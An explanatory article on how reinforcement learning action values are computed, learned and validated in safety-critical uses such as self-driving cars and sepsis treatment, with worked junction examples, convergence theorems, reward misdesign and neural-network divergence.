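# Reinforcement learning value estimates in safety-critical decisions: how they are made, how accurate they are and how to validate them

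## Decision problems, policies and action values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and finds itself in a new situation. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole sequence. Many methods use action values, also called Q-values. For each available action in each situation, the program estimates the total reward that will follow, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

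Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in a survey of validation methods, call a system safety-critical if its failure can cause loss of life or property. A wrong value estimate in such a system can therefore do more harm than one in a board game. NASA's software handbook defines the term broadly. It counts software as safety-critical if it contributes to a hazard, controls or mitigates one, runs a safety-critical function, limits damage, or detects a dangerous state and corrects it. A hazard analysis has to support the classification. By that standard, a collision-warning program that doesn't control the brakes probably qualifies, because it helps to mitigate a hazard.

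### One decision at a junction

A self-driving car stands at a junction without traffic lights. Once a second it must either wait or proceed. Its sensors distinguish two situations: another car is approaching, or the road is clear. (The numbers below are invented and chosen to make the arithmetic easy.)

The state is the situation on which the decision is based, and the actions are waiting and proceeding. The reward is the number received after each action: −1 for a second of waiting, +10 for crossing, and a further −1,000 if the car hits something on the way. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. Here the road will be clear in the next second with probability 1/4, whether or not it is clear now. Proceeding ends the episode and causes a collision in 5% of cases when another car is approaching and 0.1% when the road is clear.

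States, actions, rewards and transition probabilities together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state and reward may depend on the present state and action, but not on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The state "clear" meets this requirement only if all clear roads are alike, which they are not if low sun sometimes blinds the camera.

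A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. "Always proceed" is a policy, and so is "proceed when clear, otherwise wait". The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counted less. Each second of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, γ (gamma). With γ = 0.8, a 1,000-point penalty for a collision ten seconds away counts as about 107 points now. Choosing γ therefore means judging how much future harm matters, although γ can look like a technical setting.

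### Action values and the Bellman equations

The action value is the expected return of taking an action in a state and following a stated policy afterwards:

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\dots \mid S_0=s,\ A_0=a\right]$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action being considered, π is the policy followed afterwards, and R₁, R₂, R₃ are the rewards at successive steps. 𝔼 is the average over all possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

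Proceeding ends the episode, so its value follows at once. On a clear road it is 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 9. With a car approaching it is 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40. Waiting is harder, because its value depends on what the car does next, and next, and so on. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy cuts this regress short by expressing one value through the values one step later:

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_\pi(s',a')\Big]$$

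*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to next state *s*′, and *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward for that transition. The inner sum is over the possible next actions *a*′, and π(*a*′ | *s*′) is the probability that the policy takes each one. The value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Once the episode has ended, the remaining value is zero.

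Waiting one second and then following the policy "always proceed" is worth −1 + 0.8 × (0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × (−40)) = −23.2. The wait itself contributes only −1, and the other −22.2 comes from proceeding afterwards. An action value is therefore meaningful only when the policy it assumes is specified.

For the best policy, the average over next actions gives way to a maximum:

$$Q_*(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_*(s',a')\Big]$$

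The optimal action value *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after taking action *a* in state *s*.

For a process with finitely many states and actions these equations have exactly one solution, as Sutton and Barto explain, and the greedy policy, which takes the highest-valued action in every state, is then optimal. At the junction the solution is:

| State | Wait | Proceed |
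|---|---|---|
| Car approaching | 2 | −40 |
| Road clear | 2 | 9 |

The car should wait for a gap and then go. Waiting for a second has a reward of −1 but a value of +2, because the car may still be able to cross safely afterwards. The first practical pitfall that Bista (2026) lists for tabular methods in *Reinforcement Learning* is confusing reward with value.

### Computing values and learning them

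Someone who knows all the probabilities can compute the table without any driving. Dynamic programming does this by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. Every value starts at zero. The first pass gives waiting a value of −1 and proceeding its final values of 9 and −40. The second pass uses those results to update waiting to −1 + 0.8 × (0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × (−1)) = 0.2. The next two passes give 0.92 and about 1.35. The value of waiting converges to 2, and the remaining error shrinks by 40% with each pass.

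The transition probabilities are usually unknown. Model-free methods learn values from experienced transitions without estimating these probabilities. The simplest method averages the returns that followed each action in each state, while Q-learning adjusts a value after every step. Model-based methods compute values from probabilities that are either known or estimated. A method trained in a simulator is still model-free if it learns only from the transitions that the simulator's code produces. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) surveyed around 100 papers that use the driving simulator CARLA and found that more than 80% rely on model-free methods.

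Value estimates learned from experience can miss rare harm. If each crossing of the clear road carries a 0.1% chance of collision, a car that has crossed 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never having collided (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Without a collision, its average return is 10 instead of the expected 9, and its records contain no evidence of the error.

Designers must also choose how to store the values. A table with one entry for each state and action works when there are four entries, but backgammon has about 10²⁰ states. For problems of that size, designers fit a function, now usually a neural network, with far fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. Because all states share the parameters, experience in one state also changes the estimates in others, including states the program has never visited.

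Sutton and Barto count it as an advantage that such methods put more effort into common states than into rare ones. Their example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that played with exceptional skill. It may have chosen bad moves in a large fraction of all possible positions, but those positions hardly ever came up. This trade-off looks much worse in driving, where a good share of accidents happen in rare states.

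### Accurate values, correct rankings and safe policies

We can ask whether a set of action values is accurate, whether it ranks the actions correctly and whether the resulting policy is safe. These questions are easy to confuse, but the junction example shows that their answers can differ.

Adding 50 to every entry in the table makes every value badly wrong but does not change the car's behaviour. Waiting still has the higher value when another car is approaching (52 against 10), and proceeding still has the higher value on a clear road (59 against 52). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) note that uniformly higher values preserve the preferences between actions, while errors that differ between states and actions can damage the policy.

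(Adding a constant to the rewards is another matter. Add 5 to each reward at the junction and a second of waiting earns +4. Waiting for ever is then worth 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20, crossing a clear road is worth 14, and the best policy never leaves the line.)

A much smaller error can be dangerous. Suppose that at one junction among many, a hedge hides part of the road and the risk of collision from proceeding is 0.9%. Proceeding has a value of 1 there and waiting has a value of 2, so the car should wait. If the estimate for proceeding is too high by 1.5, the car proceeds, at nine times the risk on an ordinary clear road. The average error in the values across all junctions would still be close to zero.

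Even if the table is exact and the policy is the best one available under this reward function, a fleet of 100 cars that each cross ten clear junctions a day will have one collision a day on average. The value of 9 is the average return when 999 crossings in 1,000 return 10 and one returns −990. An action that returned 9 every time would have the same value, so expected return cannot distinguish the two actions, although measures based on the worst outcomes can.

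Averages can also hide danger by combining situations with different risks. Suppose one crossing in twenty takes place in low sun, where 2% end in a collision, and the other nineteen carry no risk. The overall risk is still 0.1%, and the value of proceeding on a "clear" road is still 9. If the state is split by light, proceeding is worth 10 in good light and −10 in low sun, where even staying put for ever, at −5, would be better. The value of 9 was correct for the state as the designer had defined it, but the definition should have included the light.

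Safety does not require accurate values. Suppose a car always takes the action with the highest value, and a faulty table assigns waiting a value of 1,000 in every state, more than any other action. The car never moves, so it never drives into anyone, but it is also useless for transport.

### What the reward function counts

An action value measures only the rewards that the designer wrote down. At the junction, proceeding has a higher value than waiting when 10 − 1,000*p* is greater than 2, where *p* is the probability of a collision, so the break-even point is *p* = 0.008. With rewards of 10, −1 and −1,000, a policy that chooses the action with the higher value will therefore accept a collision risk of up to 1 in 125 crossings, even though no one openly decided on that limit.

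Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran this kind of check on published reward functions. For nine of them, they could compare a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. The team then added a drive that reaches its destination and calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would score better. Even under the strictest reward function, driving scored better than staying parked when the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States.

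The human figures are rough because they include only collisions reported to the police and involve multiplying the teenage rate by an estimated factor for alcohol. One of the nine papers was about a racing game. But these errors do not explain a factor of 2,000, and the first comparison uses no human data.

Later papers contain similar arithmetic. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving (2024)* sets +10 for reaching the target and −5 for a collision. On these terms alone, a car that crashes on 60 of 100 trips and arrives on the other 40 averages +1 per trip, while a parked car averages zero. The base formula in *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning (2024)* subtracts 200 for a collision, adds the car's speed at every step and subtracts 0.1 per step to discourage standing still. Driving straight at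 the desired 8 metres per second adds 7.9 per step, so 26 steps outweigh the collision penalty. The paper's full formula subtracts a further 200 whenever the time to a collision falls below a threshold.

Raising the penalty to 1,000,000 points per collision makes crossing the clear road worth −990, so the best policy is to wait for ever, at −5. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a heavy penalty may teach a learner that its driving is not good enough, so that it gets stuck at not moving. They propose keeping the true penalty fixed and, during training only, starting with a lighter one and increasing it as the driving improves. At the junction, refusing to move is arguably the right result, because a car that collides once in 1,000 crossings needs better sensors, and a softer penalty would only hide that need.

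Outcomes that the reward function leaves out do not affect action values. A crossing that narrowly misses a cyclist earns the same +10 as one on an empty road. A designer can add a term for near misses or scale the penalty with impact speed, as some of the work covered in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning (2024)* does. The review found no standard that specifies these terms, and it found that ISO 26262 and SOTIF, two safety standards for road vehicles, do not define safety in a form that a designer could turn into a reward function.

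## Estimating action values in a table

Monte Carlo estimation, SARSA and Q-learning are model-free methods for filling in a table of action values. They differ in the evidence they use to estimate each value.

### Targets and step sizes

Monte Carlo estimation adds up the discounted rewards after the episode has ended. Suppose the car waits twice, each time because it sees another car approaching, then finds the road clear and crosses safely. Its rewards are −1, −1 and 10. With γ = 0.8, the return is 10 for proceeding, −1 + 0.8 × 10 = 7 for the second wait and −1 + 0.8 × 7 = 4.6 for the first. Both waits belong to the same table entry, so the estimate for waiting is the average of their returns, 5.8. This is higher than the true value of 2 because the gap in the traffic came early, and the estimate will fall as longer waits enter the average.

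The program doesn't need to store the old returns. All three methods use the same update:

$$\text{new estimate}=\text{old estimate}+\alpha\,(\text{target}-\text{old estimate})$$

The target is the latest evidence about the value, and α, the step size, is the fraction of the gap between the estimate and the target that the update closes. With α = 1/n at the *n*th visit, the estimate is the average of all the targets so far. With a constant α of 0.1, the latest target has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9% and the one before that 8.1%, so older targets affect the estimate less.

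In Monte Carlo estimation the target is the full return. It therefore contains all the luck of the rest of the episode, and nothing can change until the episode ends. SARSA and Q-learning update after every step instead. They take the reward just received and add the table's own estimate for the next state, a practice called bootstrapping. SARSA uses the entry for the action that the program takes next:

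$$\text{target}=R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

The name spells out the data it needs: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning uses the highest entry in the next state, whichever action the program takes there:

$$\text{target}=R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

In the junction example, Q-learning starts with all four table entries at zero and uses α = 0.5. The first episode is the one above. In the second, the car waits, waits again when the road is clear, and then pulls out in front of an approaching car and hits it. The last two actions are experiments.

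| Update | State and action | Reward | Next state | Target | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approaching, wait | −1 | Approaching | −1 + 0.8 × 0 = −1 | 0 → −0.5 |
| 2 | Approaching, wait | −1 | Clear | −1 + 0.8 × 0 = −1 | −0.5 → −0.75 |
| 3 | Clear, proceed | 10 | End | 10 | 0 → 5 |
| 4 | Approaching, wait | −1 | Clear | −1 + 0.8 × 5 = 3 | −0.75 → 1.125 |
| 5 | Clear, wait | −1 | Approaching | −1 + 0.8 × 1.125 = −0.1 | 0 → −0.05 |
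| 6 | Approaching, proceed | −990 | End | −990 | 0 → −495 |

The safe crossing in update 3 affected the value of waiting only in update 4, when a wait led to a state whose value had risen. Each visit passes information back only one step, so a reward at the end of a 50-step chain takes 50 episodes to affect the value of the first step. Under Q-learning, a penalty's effect spreads back only as far as the last state that offers a better alternative.

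Update 6 shows the effect of a large step size. The true value of pulling out in front of a car is −40, but a single collision lowered the estimate to −495. Four safe crossings would raise it to about −22.

Now suppose the car waits on a clear road again and then makes the same reckless experiment. Q-learning uses the higher entry for the approaching state, 1.125, so its target for the wait is −1 + 0.8 × 1.125 = −0.1. SARSA uses the entry for the action the car takes, −495, so its target is −1 + 0.8 × (−495) = −397. The targets differ because Q-learning estimates the values of the greedy policy, whatever the car does, while SARSA estimates the values of the policy the car follows, including its experiments.

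### What the convergence theorem requires

Q-learning comes with a famous guarantee. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the optimal action values with probability 1, provided that the rewards are bounded, every action occurs infinitely often in every state, and the step sizes for each state and action lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\alpha_i=\infty,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\alpha_i^2<\infty$$

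where αᵢ is the step size at the *i*th visit. The theorem also assumes a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and a separate table entry for each pair.

The condition on the plain sum ensures that the updates can correct any starting error. Step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, so half of the starting error would never be corrected. The condition on the squares makes the random variation in the estimates shrink to zero. A constant step size of 0.1 violates it, so the estimates keep moving with the latest outcomes. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfies both conditions.

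The requirement of infinitely many visits is harder to meet. Watkins and Dayan concede that it may look strong, but they point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. At the junction, it means pulling out in front of other cars infinitely many times. No finite training run can meet this condition, so the theorem is not evidence that a particular trained table is accurate, and it gives no bound on how far off the table may be after a million steps.

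The proof can be pictured as a card game. Each card records one transition, and the cards are stacked in order, with the starting values on the bottom card. The player starts at the top of the deck. To take an action in a state, the player goes down to the first card that matches both and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to the next state written on it and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player looks for the next match further down. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting value and stops. Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-learning table contains exactly the optimal values for this game, and that the game comes to resemble the real process as the deck grows.

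The values in a half-trained table are therefore correct for a world made up of the recorded transitions, weighted by the step sizes. If none of those transitions records a collision, the values are correct only for a world without collisions.

### How much data a long horizon needs

Later theorems do give finite numbers of samples. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, analysed an idealised setting in which a simulator supplies a fresh transition for every state and action in each round, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. To bring every entry within ε of its optimal value with high probability, Q-learning needs a number of samples that grows as

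$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

where |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. (The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.) The best possible method needs only the third power of 1/(1 − γ), and model-based methods achieve it.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. The table below shows how the two factors change as γ nears 1.

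| γ | Steps ahead, 1/(1 − γ) | Factor for Q-learning | Best possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 625 | 125 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 million | 1 million |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 trillion | 1 billion |

Some of this growth comes from requiring the same absolute accuracy at every γ. Values can reach 1/(1 − γ), so an error of 0.1 is 1% of the range at γ = 0.9 but only 0.1% at γ = 0.99. The fourth power is also a worst case, and many problems are probably easier. Li and colleagues prove that Q-learning cannot avoid fourth-power growth on a process with four states, where one state offers two identical actions and the higher of their two noisy estimates tends to be too high. Still, a designer who wants harm a hundred steps away to count has to choose a γ near 1, and therefore needs more data.

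Large penalties also increase the amount of data needed. The junction's rewards run from −990 to 10, so they must be divided by 1,000 to fit into a range of length 1. An error of one point then becomes an ε of 0.001, which makes 1/ε² a million.

Real experience also doesn't provide a fresh sample of every entry at once. For a learner that follows a single stream of experience, Li and colleagues replace |*S*||*A*| with 1/μ, where μ is the long-run share of steps spent on the rarest state-action pair. If the four pairs at the junction came up equally often, 1/μ would be 4. If one of them came up once in 10,000 steps, 1/μ would be 10,000, and the main term in the data requirement would be 2,500 times as large.

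The choice of step size can matter even more than γ. For example, if a state's only action always leads back to that state with a reward of zero, the action's true value is 0. The estimate starts at 1. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1/n, the *n*th update multiplies the estimate by 1 − 0.1/n, and it takes about five billion updates to reach 0.1. Progress is this slow because every target contains the old, wrong estimate, which plain averaging never discards. With a step size of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n), one of the schedules Li and colleagues analyse, the estimate after *n* updates is exactly 1/(1 + 0.1n), so it reaches 0.1 after 90 updates. Both schedules satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorem.

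### From value errors to lost reward

How much harm can a given value error do? Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, give a limit. If every estimated action value is within ε of the optimal one, then the greedy policy's expected return, from any state, falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The greedy policy picks a wrong action only if that action's estimated value is at least as high as the right action's. The first estimate may be up to ε too high and the second up to ε too low, so a single wrong choice reduces the value by at most 2ε. The policy may make such a choice at every step, so the bound is the discounted sum 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …).

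With ε = 0.5, the bound is 5 at γ = 0.8 and 100 at γ = 0.99. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 at γ = 0.99, every entry must be accurate to 0.005. If we substitute this requirement, ε = (1 − γ)/2, into the formula for the data Q-learning needs, we get a factor of 4/(1 − γ)⁶, or four trillion for each entry. This figure combines two worst cases, and the actual loss may be zero even with larger errors. At the junction, the closest two values in either state are 2 and 9, so errors below 3.5 cannot change the policy.

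The bound depends on the largest error in the table, which nobody can measure without knowing the optimal values. Singh and Yee suggest using the Bellman error instead, which is the difference between an estimate and the one implied one step later. If the Bellman error is at most δ everywhere, the value error is at most δ/(1 − γ). This substitution adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ) to the bound, so at γ = 0.99, a Bellman error of 0.01 is compatible with a value error of 1 and a loss of 200.

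A policy can also fail badly while losing little discounted reward. Singh and Yee give the example of a task whose only aim is to reach a goal, where a policy that never gets there may lose hardly any reward if γ is low enough. Discounting shrinks later harm in the same way. With γ = 0.8, a 1,000-point collision 30 seconds from now subtracts 1.24 points, so a policy that leads to that collision could still satisfy a bound that guarantees a loss below 2.

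### One disaster in a thousand tries

The theorems are about the largest error anywhere in the table, and a rare disaster can easily cause a large error. Suppose that proceeding earns +1 with probability 0.999 and −2,000 with probability 0.001, and that the episode then ends. The true value of proceeding is 0.999 − 2 = −1.001. Waiting is worth 0, so the right decision is to wait.

After 500 tries, there is a 61% chance (0.999 to the power of 500) that no disaster has happened. In that case, every target has been +1, so the estimate is at or near +1 and has the wrong sign. Estimates from separate runs would also agree closely if none of them included a disaster.

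The first disaster corrects the sign of the estimate only temporarily. With a constant step size of 0.1, it takes the estimate from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × (−2,001) = −199.1, which is far too low. Each later success then closes a tenth of the gap to +1. After *n* successes the estimate is 1 − 200.1 × 0.9ⁿ, which is positive again from the 51st success onwards. Disasters are on average 1,000 tries apart, so if the agent keeps proceeding, the estimate will have the wrong sign about 95% of the time, however long learning continues.

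(A greedy learner would stop proceeding after the disaster, and the estimate would stay at −199.1. But if it still tries a random action in 10% of its decisions, it proceeds in about 5% of them and gets through its 51 successes in roughly 1,000 decisions.)

With plain averaging, a disaster affects the estimate for longer. A single disaster keeps the average negative until the total number of tries passes 2,000. The estimate does converge eventually, but slowly. After 3,000 tries the average still has the wrong sign with a probability of about 20%, and after 10,000 tries with a probability of about 3%. By then the learner will have been through ten disasters on average, which is acceptable in a simulator that reproduces the disaster at the right rate but unacceptable on a real road.

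### Q-learning and SARSA at the edge of a cliff

Exploration also affects what the methods learn. A well-known experiment in Sutton and Barto's textbook illustrates this on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The learner starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. The learner loses 1 point for every move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. It picks a direction at random on 10% of its moves.

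Q-learning found the shortest path, 13 moves along the cliff edge, while SARSA found a longer path higher up the grid. Q-learning collected less reward per episode than SARSA during learning because it kept falling off the cliff. One move in ten was random, and a quarter of random moves pointed down, so each step along the edge had a 2.5% chance of a fall. Over the ten squares above the cliff, the chance of falling was about 22%.

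Both methods were right for the behaviour that their targets assume. The edge is safe and the shortest path is best if the learner never makes a random move, but the edge is risky if it makes one time in ten a random move. If the random moves gradually stop, SARSA's path also moves to the edge.

SARSA was the safer method during learning at the cliff, but whether it is safer elsewhere depends on where random moves cause harm. Suppose the car at the junction chooses at random in 10% of its decisions, and so takes the lower-valued action 5% of the time. The value of waiting then falls from 2 to about −1.17, because a car that waits may later pull out in front of traffic at random. Q-learning's estimate converges to 2 and SARSA's tends towards −1.17. If a passing lorry now hides part of the road for one second, proceeding carries a collision risk of 0.9%, nine times the ordinary risk, and is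 worth 1. A car using Q-learning's values would wait (2 against 1), while one using SARSA's would proceed (1 against −1.17).

SARSA's choice is correct as long as the car keeps taking random actions. If the manufacturer switches them off before selling the car, the values describe a policy that the car no longer follows, which makes the car less safe at this junction.

### Learning without trying the harmful action

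The convergence theorem holds only if the learner keeps trying every action, including unsafe ones. To estimate the value of pulling out in front of an approaching car with a standard error of 10 points, a self-driving car would have to try it about 475 times and would have about 24 collisions. This accuracy is unnecessary because the car only has to rank pulling out below waiting, and its designers knew that ranking before training began.

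One response is to do the risky exploration in a simulator. Another is to rule out harmful actions and learn only from safe ones. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) takes the second approach and requires that training never visit an unsafe state. It starts from a behaviour policy, which produces the training data, and assumes that this policy stays within a safe set of states. The policy doesn't have to perform well, but it has to vary its actions enough for the learner to find improvements.

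This creates a problem for ordinary Q-learning. An action that nobody ever tries keeps its starting value, or in a neural network whatever value the network happens to give it, and the maximum in the target may pick exactly that action. Lim and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a softer formula:

$$\text{target}=R+\gamma\lambda\ln\sum_{a'}\tilde\pi_b(a'\mid s')\,e^{Q(s',a')/\lambda}$$

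Here π̃_b is the behaviour policy with a little probability added to every action, and λ sets how strongly the formula penalises departures from it. Suppose the usual action in the next state has a probability of 0.99 and a value of 1, while an untried action has a probability of 0.01 and an unfounded value of 3. The ordinary maximum is 3. With λ = 1 the soft version is 1.06, so the untried action has little influence, but with λ = 0.2 the soft version rises to 2.08.

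The final policy weights each action by the same product of probability and exponentiated value. In this example, it takes the untried action 7% of the time with λ = 1 and more than 99% of the time with λ = 0.2. The formula discourages untried actions without forbidding them, and how strongly it does so depends on λ, which someone has to choose.

Lim and colleagues first tested their method on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes in the ice. They used one behaviour policy written by hand, which never steps into a hole, and another learned from a set of safe runs. Their method and ordinary Q-learning both learned better policies than the behaviour policy that supplied the data. Their method learned faster and varied less across five runs. Ordinary Q-learning gave higher values to squares near the holes.

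FrozenLake is an easy test, though, because its only reward is +1 for reaching the goal, so an untried step into a hole keeps a value of 0, the lowest possible value. In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task, where every move loses a point, a learner kept away from the edge by a safe behaviour policy would have negative values for everything it had tried and 0 for stepping off. The plain greedy policy would then step off the cliff. Whether the softer formula prevents this depends on λ.

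The second test, CartPole, involves balancing a pole on a moving cart and uses neural networks instead of a table. The team counted any lean beyond 9 degrees as unsafe. With two actions to choose from, the method learned to balance the pole for the full 500 steps, while most rival methods failed or were unstable. Its value estimates were close to the policy's actual returns, and the pole leaned less than it did under rival methods with similar returns. But when the force on the cart could vary continuously and the behaviour policy came from recorded data, the method performed poorly and its estimates no longer matched the returns. Lim and colleagues attribute this to an imperfect copy of the behaviour policy.

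They also acknowledge that a policy fitted to safe data may not stay safe, and that in practice their formulation allows a small probability of unsafe states. The hardest part is left to the designer, who must already have a safe and varied policy. An ordinary controller is enough for balancing a pole on a cart, but it is less clear where such a policy would come from for driving in city traffic.

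### A table for sepsis

Four entries are enough to explain the methods, but too few to show how they perform on a problem of realistic size. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) presents a benchmark built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Each step covers four hours. The 716 states consist of groups of patient measurements formed by a clustering program, plus the states that mark survival, death and the end of an episode. Each of the 25 actions combines a dose of intravenous fluid with a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

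A patient who survives earns a reward of 1 and a patient who dies earns 0. There are no other rewards and γ is 1, so the expected return is simply the probability of survival. (The data formula of Li and colleagues would give infinity at γ = 1. Watkins and Dayan extend their theorem to this case, provided that every episode is bound to end.)

The table has 716 × 25 = 17,900 entries. The records contain an average of 13.27 steps per patient, or about 226,000 steps in all, which averages fewer than 13 per entry. Doctors also use some treatments far more often than others. The benchmark therefore uses a threshold of 20 occurrences in the records to decide which actions are admissible in each state. If a learner picks any other action, the simulator behaves as if the learner had picked an admissible one at random.

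This rule explains why a policy that chooses treatments at random has the same survival rate in the simulator, 0.78, as the estimated policy of the real doctors. Choudhary and colleagues point out that the simulator contains only treatments that doctors often used, so even a random choice is reasonable. The best possible policy reaches 0.88, so a learner can improve on either policy by at most ten percentage points. It also cannot learn how harmful a very bad treatment would be.

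The team tuned five methods and ran each for 500,000 simulated patients, repeating every run with 1,000 random seeds. All five stored their values or policies in tables, even those that normally use neural networks. The team considered a method converged once its average return over the last 1,000 episodes was within 0.1% of its average over the last 10,000.

| Method | Episodes until convergence | Survival rate |
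|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 105,300 | 0.79 |
| Q-learning | 285,800 | 0.84 |
| Deep Q-network | 241,500 | 0.86 |
| Soft actor-critic | 324,000 | 0.83 |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 386,900 | 0.86 |

Convergence here means only that the score had stopped changing. SARSA's score stopped changing first, but it was hardly better than chance. Q-learning needed nearly 17 times as many patients as the original records contain, and still gained only six of the ten available points. Exploration may account for some of the shortfall, because the scores appear to have been measured during learning.

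With survival rates between 0.78 and 0.84, those 285,800 episodes include about 46,000 to 63,000 simulated deaths. Choudhary and colleagues found the optimum of 0.88 without simulating any patients, by running dynamic programming on transition probabilities they had estimated from the hospital records. They warn against using the benchmark to draw conclusions about treatment.

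## Estimating action values with a neural network

The sepsis table has only 716 states because a clustering program merged thousands of patients into groups. Without that kind of merging, a table soon becomes too large to fill. Suppose the car at the junction measures six quantities, such as its own speed and the other car's distance, and the designer divides each into 20 levels. That makes 64 million states and, with two actions, 128 million entries. At one decision a second, the car would need about four years to visit every entry, even if it never repeated one. A seventh quantity would raise this to about 80 years.

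Wider levels shrink the table, but they put situations with different risks into the same state. Updating one entry also doesn't change the others. If 50 km/h and 55 km/h fall into different levels, a hundred collisions at 50 km/h leave the entry for 55 km/h at its starting value.

A neural network takes the measurements as they are and returns one value for each action. It often has millions of adjustable parameters, written θ. Training changes them in small steps to move the outputs closer to a set of targets.

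### The deep Q-network

The best-known method of this kind is the deep Q-network, or DQN. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, describe it as Q-learning recast as a series of regression problems. For each recorded transition, DQN computes a target and then adjusts θ to reduce the squared difference between the target and the network's own estimate:

$$\text{loss}=\Big(R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)-Q(s,a;\theta)\Big)^2$$

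The target is the same as in the table version, except that it uses a second set of parameters, θ⁻, from the target network, an older copy of the main network. DQN holds the copy fixed for a while, then replaces its parameters with the current ones. Without the copy, every adjustment to θ would also change the target. In the settings that Nagarajan and colleagues report, DQN adjusts its parameters once every four steps and refreshes the copy every 2,500 adjustments.

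DQN draws the transitions in small random batches from a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. Random sampling helps because successive seconds of driving are nearly identical, and a network trained only on the last ten minutes of empty road could lose what it had learned about traffic. The buffer also lets the network use each transition many times. However, random batches seldom include rare events. If ten of a million stored transitions end in a collision, only about one in every 3,100 batches of 32 will contain one of them.

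### Why the convergence guarantee is lost

Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem assumes a separate table entry for each state and action. Bista lists assuming that this guarantee extends to neural networks as a practical pitfall. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings. Values can grow without limit when a method combines the "deadly triad" of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which is data from a different policy than the one whose values the method estimates.

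The problem can occur even when the value function has only one parameter, *w*. Suppose a car passes two points on its way to a junction. At the first point it can only continue. At the second it can continue or stop, and either choice ends the episode. Every reward is zero, so every true value is zero. The value function assigns continuing a value of *w* at the first point and 2*w* at the second, and it assigns stopping the correct value of 0. Setting *w* = 0 would make every estimate exact.

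Let *w* start at 1, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The greedy policy drives on at the second point, because 2 is more than 0. The target at the first point is therefore 0.9 × 2*w* = 1.8*w*, and the update is

$$w \leftarrow w+0.1\,(1.8w-w)=1.08w$$

Each update raises the estimate towards its target but raises the target by more. After 10 updates *w* is 2.2, after 50 it is 47 and after 100 it is about 2,200.

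Data from the second point would correct this. When the car drives on there, the target is 0 and the estimate is 2*w*. The estimate changes by twice any change in *w*, so the update changes *w* to *w* + 0.1 × (0 − 2*w*) × 2 = 0.6*w*. If every recorded driver drives on, each episode contains both updates and multiplies *w* by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.65, so the values converge to zero. But if the recorded drivers stop there nine times out of ten, ten episodes contain the second update only once and multiply *w* by 1.08¹⁰ × 0.6 = 1.3, so the values diverge.

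Removing any one part of the triad solves the problem here. Data from the greedy policy contain the corrections. Without bootstrapping, the target at the first point would be the observed return of 0, and *w* would shrink by 10% with each update. If the values were stored in a table, the entry for the second point would fall to zero whenever a driver drove on, and the entry for the first point would follow.

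DQN contains all three parts, and its replay buffer holds data from older policies. The target network only slows the divergence. If the recorded drivers always stop, *w* moves towards 1.8 times its old value while the target network is fixed, and the target network then copies the new value. Ten refreshes with enough updates in between would multiply *w* by about 350.

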